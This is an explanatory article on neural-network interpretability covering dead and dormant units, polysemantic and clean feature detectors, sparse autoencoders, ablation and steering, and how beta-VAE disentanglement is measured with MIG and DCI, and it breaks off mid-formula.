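# Clean feature detectors, disentangled representations and the effect of dead units in neural networks

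## Units, features and dead units

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers made up of units, also called neurons. In trained networks, researchers find some units that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image or a particular word, some that respond to several things with no evident connection, and some that never respond. It might be that when some units in a layer stop responding, each remaining unit ends up responding to several things.

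A single unit does very little. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The unit then passes z through an activation function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of two side-by-side pixels, each between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1 for the left pixel, a weight of −1 for the right and a bias of −0.5. It turns on only when the left pixel is brighter than the right by more than 0.5, so it crudely detects one kind of vertical edge. More generally, each unit has a boundary in the space of possible inputs, and it is on for inputs on one side and off for inputs on the other (Norton, 2026, *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*).

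Training adjusts the weights and biases, usually from a random start. The training algorithm computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "vertical edge here" or "inside an HTML tag". The word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has discovered but people have not. The third, which they preferred but admitted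 is slightly circular, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit. The circularity matters for dead units because this definition guarantees that networks with enough units have clean ones. The looser definition, a property that the network represents, leaves that open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the activity representing a feature must predict the concept, and that changing this activity must cause a matching change in the network's behaviour.

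A layer of two units produces two numbers for each input, which mark a point on a plane. A layer of 500 units marks a point in a space of 500 dimensions, called activation space. On the standard account each feature has its own direction in this space, and when several features are present their contributions add up:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here h is the point, f₁ is the strength of the first feature in this input, and d₁ is its direction. Barez and colleagues treat this account as a useful approximation. Researchers have used simple linear methods to find and manipulate many features in real networks, but they have also found representations that do not fit this account.

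A feature sits on one unit when its direction runs along that unit's axis, so that only that unit's output changes with the feature. When the direction lies at an angle to the axes, the feature is spread over several units. Some layers encourage features to line up with the axes. A ReLU, for example, acts on each unit separately, which gives the layer what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. The residual stream of a language model, the running total that each layer adds to, has no function acting on its units separately. One could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same network. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it only makes sense to ask whether a unit is interpretable where the basis is privileged, and they warn that even there features often fail to line up with the axes.

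A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. A feature detector is a unit whose activity indicates that one particular feature is present. Finding a few inputs that activate a unit is not enough to show that it is a feature detector.

"Disentangled" describes a whole representation in which each dimension follows one underlying factor of the data, such as the position of an object in a picture, and ignores the others. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe the intuition that a change in one factor should change one dimension, but note that no formal definition is widely accepted. Work on disentanglement usually assumes a few factors, far fewer than the dimensions of the data, while work on polysemantic units usually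 assumes a great many features, most of them absent from any given input. A result about disentanglement therefore does not automatically apply to polysemantic units.

### Mixed units with and without a shortage

Units can mix features thoroughly even when there are enough units for every feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two features and two units. At first each feature has its own unit. Then the two feature directions turn by 45 degrees, so that unit A carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and unit B carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

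| Features present | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

After the rotation, both units respond to both features, so an observer who studies either unit alone will call it polysemantic. The feature directions are still at right angles, however, and we can recover the features exactly from the two units as f₁ = (A + B)/√2 and f₂ = (B − A)/√2. The mixing depends on the axes along which the observer measures.

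The table shows values before any ReLU. A plain ReLU would turn the −0.71 into zero and lose information. For example, the second feature alone at strength 2 would give the same two outputs as both features at strength 1. A bias of 0.71 on unit A prevents this if the features stay between 0 and 1. A ReLU layer with suitable biases can therefore hold the rotated version too.

If one of the two units is removed, the two features must share a single dimension. This is the smallest case of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues let the remaining dimension represent f₁ − f₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1. A positive value means the first feature is present, and a negative value means the second is. When both are present they cancel, and the result is the same as when neither is present. This is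 an example of interference, an error in reading one feature caused by another active feature whose direction overlaps with it. The harm from interference depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present independently in one input out of ten, both are present in only one out of a hundred.

The rotated pair and the overloaded dimension can look alike in the responses of single units. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that polysemantic units in real networks do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

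### Dead units and the zero gradient

A dead unit outputs zero on every input in a stated dataset. The edge detector above becomes dead if its bias changes from −0.5 to −1.5. Two brightness values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so z never rises above −0.5.

Ordinary training cannot repair such a unit from its own side. Write L for the loss on one input and a for the unit's output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the first incoming weight is

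∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂a × ReLU′(z) × x₁

The middle factor, the slope of the ReLU, is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z is negative on every input, the product is always zero, however large the network's error. The gradient for the bias is also zero, because it is the same product with 1 in place of x₁. The outgoing weights do not change either, because their gradients contain the factor a, which is also zero. A gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Moving the detector's bias from −1.5 to −1.49 leaves its output at zero on every input, so the gradient is zero even though a bias of −0.5 would work well.

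A unit is dead only if it outputs zero on all the inputs, and brief inactivity is not enough. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a tiny network in which a ReLU becomes inactive during training and later becomes active again. It reserves the word "dead" for units that stay inactive for all or almost all of training.

The argument also assumes that the unit's inputs are fixed. If earlier layers are still learning, they can change those inputs until z turns positive somewhere. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) describe an asymmetry in which weights move freely while a unit is active, but an inactive unit recovers only if the boundary between active and inactive shifts. When they trained an image classifier, few of the units that had gone inactive recovered. In a smaller test, they replaced the usual training updates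 with random noise that reached every weight, including those of inactive units. Far fewer dead units built up, as expected if units stay dead because they receive no updates. In Norton's game-playing agents, the layers before the units never change, so they cannot revive a dead unit.

### Dormant units and rarely active ones

Many studies use a looser criterion than death. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the score is at or below a threshold τ. If a layer has four units with average absolute outputs of 2, 1, 0.96 and 0.04, the layer's average is 1 and the last unit scores 0.04. That unit is dormant at τ = 0.1, the value they used in most of their later experiments, but not at τ = 0.025. Because the score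 is relative, a unit can become dormant without any change in its own output if the outputs of other units in its layer grow larger.

A dormant unit may still learn. If it activates even weakly on some inputs, its ReLU has a slope of 1 on those inputs, so its weights can receive a gradient. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses "silent" only for units with both zero output and zero gradient. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that in newer architectures the size of a unit's output often does not reflect its potential to learn.

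Units that fire only on rare inputs are the most awkward case here, because a very selective detector is off nearly all the time and can look dead. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the OPT family of language models. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 percent of the units never activated. They point out that these units may be unable to activate, or may respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the data. The counting rule can also make a working detector look dead. Norton's main rule counts a unit as alive if z is positive on at least 1 percent of the inputs, so it would count a perfect detector of something that occurs once in a thousand inputs as dead. A count of dead units should therefore be reported with the dataset and rule used.

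### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that match no unit, researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild the activations at one place in a model as a sum of a few learned directions. From those activations it computes a much larger set of values called latents, most of them zero on any given input, and adds up one direction for each active latent, scaled by that latent's value. Barez and colleagues give the standard training objective as the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' absolute values. Each direction usually has a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its directions, without setting any more latents to zero. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature of the model under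 study. In Norton's experiments on the language model GPT-2 small, the SAE has 6,144 latents, eight times the 768 dimensions of the activations. Latents are often ReLU units themselves, and they can die too. Single units are still relevant, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units in a language model's feedforward layers are as sparse a feature basis as SAEs.

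### The claim as a chain

The claim under examination is that when some units die, the network must still store the same features in fewer working units, so the remaining units respond to mixtures of features. Each step in this argument needs its own kind of evidence.

That units die is a matter of observation. Researchers run a dataset through the network and count.

It is harder to observe whether the deaths leave a layer with too few units, because the layer may have had more than it needed. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant units from game-playing agents during training and saw no loss of performance, which suggests that those units would not have become active again. This result does not show whether the remaining units had too many features to represent. Some of Norton's agents reached expert play in Pong with only 3 to 8 of their 64 units live, but they needed much longer training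 than an ordinary agent.

A network that is short of room can drop some features, though it is easy to assume that it must still store them all. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and left out the other three. Theory and experiments on small networks like this one can identify when a shortage of room makes features share dimensions and when it makes the network drop some of them.

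Testing the final step requires measuring mixing while varying the number of working units. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) does this on a small logical task, measuring feature capacity (the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself) and the overlap between units' weights. However, a network built narrow is not the same as a wide one whose units died partway through training. Comparisons between whole trained models are closer to practice, but these models differ in many ways besides their dead units. In the OPT models they studied, Voita and colleagues found units that respond to a single word and its variants in the same half of the network that has many dead units, which is the opposite of what the chain alone would predict.

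## Clean feature detectors found in trained networks

To test whether dead units leave the remaining units responding to mixtures, researchers must first be able to tell a clean unit from a mixed one. Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier. In 1962, Hubel and Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in a small part of the visual field, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues recount in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Barez and colleagues trace the modern history of such work on artificial networks to Zeiler and Fergus, who found in 2014 that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and that deeper layers responded to more complex patterns.

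### An edge detector worked by hand

Image networks commonly use convolutional layers, in which a unit applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. For example, a unit might have a 3×3 filter in which every row is (−1, 0, 1), a bias of −1 and a ReLU. At each position, the unit adds the three pixels in the right column, subtracts the three in the left column, and subtracts 1. The ReLU then turns any negative result into zero.

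| Patch | Rows, top to bottom | Right column minus left | After the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vertical edge, bright on the right | 001, 001, 001 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| diagonal edge | 000, 001, 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| horizontal edge | 000, 000, 111 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| uniform | 111, 111, 111 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| vertical edge, bright on the left | 100, 100, 100 | −3 | −4 | 0 |

The unit detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. It responds more weakly to the diagonal edge, which has some of the left-to-right contrast that the filter measures, so this response doesn't mean the unit detects a second feature. The diagonal edge gives an output of 1, but so does a perfectly vertical edge at two-thirds of full brightness (3 × ⅔ − 1 = 1). You therefore can't tell from a weak output alone whether the patch contains a poor example of the unit's feature or a good example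 of something else.

We know what this unit detects because we chose its weights. For a trained unit, researchers have to work that out from its behaviour and connections.

### Top-activating inputs

The usual first step is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that produce a unit's highest outputs. If they all show the same thing, that is a candidate for the unit's feature. If they fall into unrelated groups, the unit is probably polysemantic. According to Black and colleagues, this is how researchers usually find polysemantic units. One of their examples is a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier long used as a test case for this kind of work. The unit's top images show dog noses and metal poles. Another example, a unit in the language model GPT2-Medium, responds strongly to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

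The inputs that most strongly activate a unit are less informative about what it detects when they are all similar than when they are varied. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 whose top images include many clocks. Further tests showed that the unit detects curves at one orientation, including those in clock rims, though the top images alone could easily have led someone to call it a clock detector.

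In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. A likely reason is that a layer tends to place similar images near one another in activation space. The image farthest along any direction therefore probably has similar images close by, and these rank next. The top ten images can then look alike even if the network doesn't use that direction.

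Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this by replacing the viewer's impression with a count. They assembled images in which people had labelled more than a thousand visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the output level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions in the dataset, and marked the image regions above that level. They then compared the marked regions with the regions that people had labelled with each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

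IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

If the unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 600 and they share 400, the score is 400 / 1,200, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if its score over the whole dataset was above 0.04.

They applied this method to a layer of 256 units in a network trained to recognise scenes, then rotated the layer's axes at random and counted again. The rotated layer matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less. Random directions may well have coherent top images, but in this network they matched labelled concepts much less often than the units did. A later layer could undo the rotation and classify exactly as well, so training had produced clean units even though the network did not need them to be accurate.

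Bau and colleagues found fewer clean units in a network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, than in one trained without it. They suspect this is because batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes more freely. Despite having fewer clean units, the network with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate.

Network Dissection is a lenient test of whether a unit is clean. Regions of 1,000 and 1,080 pixels reach the threshold score of 0.04 if they share only 80 pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. When a unit matched several concepts, they kept only the best match, so a unit that responds to both cats and cars could count as a cat detector. The method also depends on the available labels. For units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 percent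 of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37 percent in the first, where the dataset had few suitable words. They accepted 91 percent of human-written labels in the last layer and 82 percent in the first.

### The full range of activations

Strong outputs are rare, so a test confined to them ignores most of the times a unit fires. Cammarata and colleagues therefore examined their curve unit, number 379 in layer 3b, over its whole range. It fires in 11 percent of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sampled the same number of image patches from each band of activation, more than 800 in total, and labelled them by hand without seeing the unit's outputs. The strongest outputs came from curves at the unit's preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation produced the most negative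 values before the ReLU.

How much the weak outputs matter depends on how one counts them. If every case counts equally, the strong responses to clear curves are too rare to show up on a chart. Cammarata and colleagues preferred to weight each case by the size of the output, which gives each kind of input a share of the unit's average output. Clear and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of that average. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. When they traced which earlier units had driven the response, they found a faint curve in many patches labelled as having none. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim that the unit is clean depend partly on a judgement about the other 45 percent.

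Suppose a language model has a unit that seems to detect HTML tags, the codes in angle brackets that mark up web pages. Of 1,000,000 tokens, 10,000 are inside tags. The unit fires on 12,000 tokens, 9,000 of which are inside tags.

precision = 9,000 / 12,000 = 75%

recall = 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%

Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall inside tags, and recall is the share of tag tokens on which it fires. Both look fairly high. Only 1 percent of all tokens are in tags, compared with 75 percent of the tokens on which the unit fires. Whether it is a clean tag detector depends on the 3,000 tokens outside tags on which it also fires. If they belong to other kinds of markup, such as link codes, the unit is a clean detector, but "inside markup" is a better label for it. If they are stray brackets and odd characters, it is a noisy tag detector. If they are unrelated to markup, such as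 the names of chess openings, it is polysemantic. Precision and recall are the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires reading the 3,000 tokens.

The size of the outputs also matters. Suppose the 3,000 are chess openings and the unit's average output is 4 on tag tokens and 0.5 on chess tokens. Tags then supply 36,000 of its total output of 37,500, or 96 percent. If its average output is 4 on both, tags supply 75 percent. If the two kinds of token also had the same distribution of outputs, looking at the top 20 inputs would probably reveal the chess openings, because the chance of all 20 being tags would be about 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. But if chess tokens never produce outputs as high as the best tag tokens, the top 20 will all be tags, however many chess tokens make the unit fire.

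Researchers have found real units of this general kind since 2015. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux operating system's source code. These networks were LSTMs, whose units, called cells, carry a value from one character to the next. The researchers coloured each character in a passage by a cell's value, which showed where the cell was off as well as on. One cell was on inside quotation marks and kept track of a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through only 100 characters at a time. Another cell's value started high on each new line and declined until the line ended. Others were on inside code comments or rose with the code's indentation.

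Karpathy also looked inside a network trained on the source text of Wikipedia. One unit was on inside web addresses and off outside them. Another was on inside the double square brackets that mark a link, turning on only after the second opening bracket. This markup detector is similar to the invented HTML unit. Karpathy estimated that about 5 percent of units did something recognisable, but the evidence for each is a few coloured passages, which cannot show what else in the data the unit responds to.

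More recent candidates come with automatically generated labels. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of units and SAE latents, lists two for unit 726 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. One describes upcoming information, signalled by "here" or a colon, and the other describes punctuation in locations and website links. Neither has a score for how well it predicts the unit's activity. Neuronpedia also lists a latent with the short label "file extensions" and a longer one that covers link markup, file names and web addresses. Each pair of labels could describe one feature or two, and only examining the full range of activations could show which.

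### Synthetic stimuli

Ordinary data rarely contain the inputs needed to tell two explanations of a unit apart, so researchers make their own. In feature visualisation, they adjust the pixels of an image step by step to raise the unit's output, so everything they add is there because it made the unit fire more. When Cammarata and colleagues did this for curve units, they always got curves, even when they also optimised for variety among the images.

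*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a contrasting case, unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation of the unit produced the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This is good evidence that the unit is mixed, rather than detecting some subtle property that all three share.

These images show only what drives a unit hardest. To see how a unit's response changes, Cammarata and colleagues drew simple curves and varied their orientation and curvature. The best drawings raised the unit's output to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. Colour and brightness made little difference. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and weakly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. This could have meant that it responds to any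 shape pointing the right way, so they also drew angles, which only partly match the preferred curve, like the diagonal edge in the table above. The unit fired when one side of an angle lined up with part of that curve, but less strongly than for a curve, and its output rose as they rounded off the corner.

They also rotated natural images that made one curve unit fire. As its response faded, the unit for the next orientation took over. But the ten curve units in layer 3b do not cover the circle evenly. Units in the same layer that respond to curves at two different orientations cover some of the gaps, and researchers have since found curve features in such gaps that are represented by combinations of units. A layer can therefore contain both a family of clean units and closely related features that have no unit of their own. A clean unit is also not necessarily reliable, since barely visible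 changes to a drawing could move the output by several standard deviations.

### Reading the weights

The weights of the 3×3 edge filter are easy to read because its inputs are pixels. A deeper unit takes its inputs from other units, so its weights make sense only if we already know what those units detect. Olah and colleagues interpreted the weights of the curve units in this way. Each curve unit has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. These weights are arranged along a curve, so the unit adds up evidence for a matching piece of curve at each point. The weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The researchers saw no sign that something other than curves could also make the units fire, though they did not understand many of the smaller weights. In the follow-up article *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of a new network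 by hand according to this scheme, and its curve units responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Reading the weights can also show that a unit is clean when it appears to mix features. InceptionV1 has units that respond to dog heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues traced them back to separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other until a later unit combines them. The combined unit is still clean, since "dog head" covers everything that makes it fire. In other cases, a better description is enough to explain a unit's responses. Cammarata and colleagues found a unit that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles, for no obvious reason. The images that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, which suggests that it detects those rims.

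In InceptionV1, a clean feature becomes mixed from one layer to the next. Layer 4c has a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues argue that this saves units for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. This mixing doesn't require any units to be dead. The weights show that it happens, but whether a shortage of units caused it is a matter of interpretation.

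A network's weights can reveal feature detectors that have not been observed to activate. In a language model, a component called an attention head gathers information from the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows that a simple linear summary of that text can approximate the combined output of many first-layer heads in GPT2-Small. Using this method with the weights and a single sample text uncovered hundreds of first-layer units that respond to the general character of a passage. Some of them never activated on the sample, so a count of dead units based on that text alone would have included them.

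### Ablation and steering

A unit can pass every test described so far without affecting the network's answers. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. To test whether a unit has an effect, researchers ablate it by fixing its output at zero, or at its average over a dataset, and see what changes. The average is often safer, because a zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Steering generalizes ablation by multiplying the unit's output by a number α, where 1 changes nothing and 0 removes the unit's contribution.

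Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, applied both methods to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They first looked for the units behind subject-verb agreement, such as the choice of "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Their measure m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form. They fixed every unit outside a chosen set at its average and calculated

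faithfulness = (m with only the set working − m with nothing working) / (m of the full model − m with nothing working)

A value of 1 means that the set accounts for all of the model's performance on the task. About 200 units were enough to come close to 1, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. This is a small group in a model with hundreds of thousands of units, but it is far more than one unit per rule.

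A second task came closer to single detectors. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 units that strongly influenced the answer and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Steering changed the top answer for every group except the one labelled "state", so the test did not support that group's descriptions, though they were plausible.

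They then steered a single unit in layer 23, described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, on a set of 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. One unit can therefore have a large effect on one step of reasoning. This doesn't show that the unit is clean, because a unit that also had an unrelated function in other contexts would have given the same result on these questions. The unit descriptions may also be unreliable, since one of the units that favours the answer "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'".

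Ablation also suggests a different definition of polysemanticity. The usual definition is based on what a unit responds to. A causal definition would instead call a unit polysemantic if changing its output altered the network's behaviour on several unrelated things. For example, the invented HTML unit might fire on both tags and chess openings. If removing it makes the model worse at predicting the ends of tags but has no effect on text about chess, the unit is polysemantic by the usual definition but not by the causal one. If both get worse, it is polysemantic by both definitions.

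Most reports of mixed units, including those from InceptionV1 and GPT2-Medium, rely on what the units respond to. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength, placing claims that it can be read from the activations near the bottom and claims that require an intervention near the top. By that standard, most known polysemantic units are polysemantic only in the weaker sense. Under the causal definition, however, a unit may look unused when it is only replaceable, because other units that carry the same feature may compensate for its removal.

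### How common clean units are

The share of clean units depends on the network and the test, so no one has a general figure. By 2020, researchers studying InceptionV1 felt they understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 units well, with a much larger share understood in the early layers. Units in language models have seemed less clean. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the units they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found many polysemantic units in the Pythia family of models, though small combinations of these units could pick out a concept cleanly. Yet the OPT models contain units that respond to a single word, and Arora and colleagues found small groups of influential units in a much newer model.

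Some of this variation depends on the design of the units. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) reports that changing a language model's activation function substantially increased the share of units that seemed to match a recognisable concept, with little or no loss in performance. The people judging the units did not know which version of the model each one came from. Arora and colleagues suggest that more recent designs, such as those in which only part of a layer processes each token, may also favour units that are easier to interpret. Testing whether dead units cause mixed ones therefore requires comparing networks with the same activation function and architecture.

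## Why disentangled dimensions are valued, and how they are measured

If dead units make the remaining ones respond to mixtures of features, how much that matters depends on how useful clean dimensions are. Clean dimensions are easier for people to read and edit, but it is less clear whether they also make a network work better. The scores researchers use to measure them can also miss the kind of mixing dead units might cause.

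### Reasons for wanting one factor per dimension

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argue in *Representation Learning* that a representation should be more robust to the variation in natural data if it separates the factors that produce the data. For a photograph, these factors include the light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of their surfaces, and shadows can create outlines where no object has an edge. The factors tend to vary independently, and only a few of them change from one moment to the next.

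Researchers also expect a disentangled representation to transfer better to new tasks, since different tasks often depend on some of the same factors. Disentangling separates these factors, whereas invariance removes some of them. For example, a network that names objects could discard all information about lighting, but a later task, such as estimating the time of day, might need it. Designers often can't tell in advance which factors will matter, so Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

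*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that a learner could concentrate on the few dimensions relevant to a new task, which should make the task much easier to learn. How much easier depends on the learner. Suppose the task depends on one factor. If that factor has its own dimension, a decision tree, which tests one dimension at a time, may need only one test. If the axes are rotated so that every dimension mixes all the factors, the tree needs many tests to approximate the same boundary, and more examples to place them. A linear classifier that treats all directions alike gains nothing from clean dimensions, because it learns the rotated boundary just as easily as the original one.

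Clean dimensions are also easier to read and edit, because each needs only one label and editing it changes only one property. In the rotated pair of units described earlier, A carries (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and B carries (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Raising A by 1 raises the first feature by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71. To raise the first feature alone by 1, you have to raise both A and B by 0.71. That is easy if you know the direction, but you can't work it out from either unit on its own.

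### The β-VAE objective

Much of the work on learning disentangled dimensions uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each input into a few numbers, called latents, and rebuilds the input from them. For each latent, an encoder network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. The model then draws a value z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from these values. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, maximises

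L = E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original input x, so it rewards accurate rebuilding. In the second term, q(z|x) is the distribution from which the model draws the latents for that input, and p(z) is a fixed reference distribution in which every latent is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second. For one latent it is

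KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

This is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. When μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, it is 0.82 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The factor β sets the penalty for each nat, and β = 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues treat the KL term as an upper limit on how much information the latents carry about the input. To carry more, a latent must vary its mean more across inputs or reduce its noise, and both raise the KL. They trained two models on images of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latents, and in places a small change in one latent made the spot jump. The model with β = 150 used two latents, and small changes in either moved the spot smoothly.

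A heavy penalty on information explains why a model would use few latents, but not why those latents would line up with the factors. Burgess and colleagues suggest that they do so because factors differ in how much they matter for rebuilding an image. Drawing a shape a few pixels out of place causes more error than drawing it slightly too large, so the model should encode position with less noise than size. The encoder sets the noise separately for each latent, so it can give position and size different amounts of noise only if they are on different latents.

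"Understanding disentangling in β-VAE" tested part of this idea by giving a simplified model the true factors behind dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and gradually raising the permitted KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model encoded only position. It began to encode scale at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation later. This supports the view that some factors improve reconstruction more per nat than others. However, the model received the factors already separated, so the test can't show that a β-VAE would separate them itself.

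Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, offer another explanation. They split the average KL into three parts: the information the latents carry about which training example they came from, the statistical dependence among the latents (called total correlation), and the distance of each latent's overall distribution from the reference. A β-VAE increases the penalty on all three. Chen and colleagues increased only the penalty on total correlation, and their models scored higher for disentanglement than β-VAEs while fitting the data better.

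### Latents that switch off

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input gives the decoder only noise, and its KL is zero. A β-VAE leaves a latent in this state when using it would increase the KL term, multiplied by β, by more than it would increase the first term of the objective. Suppose using one more latent would raise the first term by 3 nats and the KL by 1 nat. The objective would rise by 2 nats at β = 1, so training favours using the latent, but it would fall by 1 nat at β = 4, so training favours leaving it unused.

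An inactive latent differs from a dead ReLU unit because the KL penalty, rather than the flat part of an activation function, keeps it off. It can become active if the penalty is relaxed. In Burgess and colleagues' test on dSprites, the latents for scale, shape and rotation carried no information at first and became informative as the permitted KL rose.

Inactive latents can therefore coexist with disentangled ones. In their large study of disentanglement, Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten latents. The images in dSprites vary in only five ways, so on that dataset five latents could switch off and still leave one for each factor. In the experiment with the blurred spot, the model with fewer active latents was cleaner. But a model needs at least as many active latents as factors to keep each factor on its own latent. With a single active latent, the blurred-spot model would have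 had to drop one of the two positions or put both on the same latent.

### MIG and DCI

Chen and colleagues proposed the Mutual Information Gap (MIG) to measure disentanglement when the true factors are known. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(v) is the uncertainty about a factor v, which is 1 bit if the factor is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mutual information I(z; v) is the amount by which knowing a dimension z reduces that uncertainty. For K factors,

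MIG = (1/K) × Σₖ (I₁ₖ − I₂ₖ) / H(vₖ)

where I₁ₖ is the highest mutual information that any dimension has with factor k, and I₂ₖ is the second highest.

For example, let f₁ and f₂ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If A carries f₁ and B carries f₂, the highest mutual information for each factor is 1 bit and the second highest is 0, so MIG is 1. Rotating the axes and leaving out the √2 gives A = f₁ − f₂ and B = f₁ + f₂. Half the time A is 1 or −1, which determines f₁, and the other half it is 0, which gives no information about f₁. A therefore carries half a bit about f₁, and so does B. The same is true for f₂, so both gaps are zero and MIG is 0.

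The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, begin by training a predictor for each factor and recording how much each dimension contributes to it. As *DCI-ES* (2022) explains, disentanglement is about how many factors each dimension captures, completeness is about how many dimensions it takes to capture each factor, and informativeness is how accurately the predictors recover the factors. To score a dimension for disentanglement, turn its contributions to the K factors into shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1 and calculate

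D = 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log_K pⱼ

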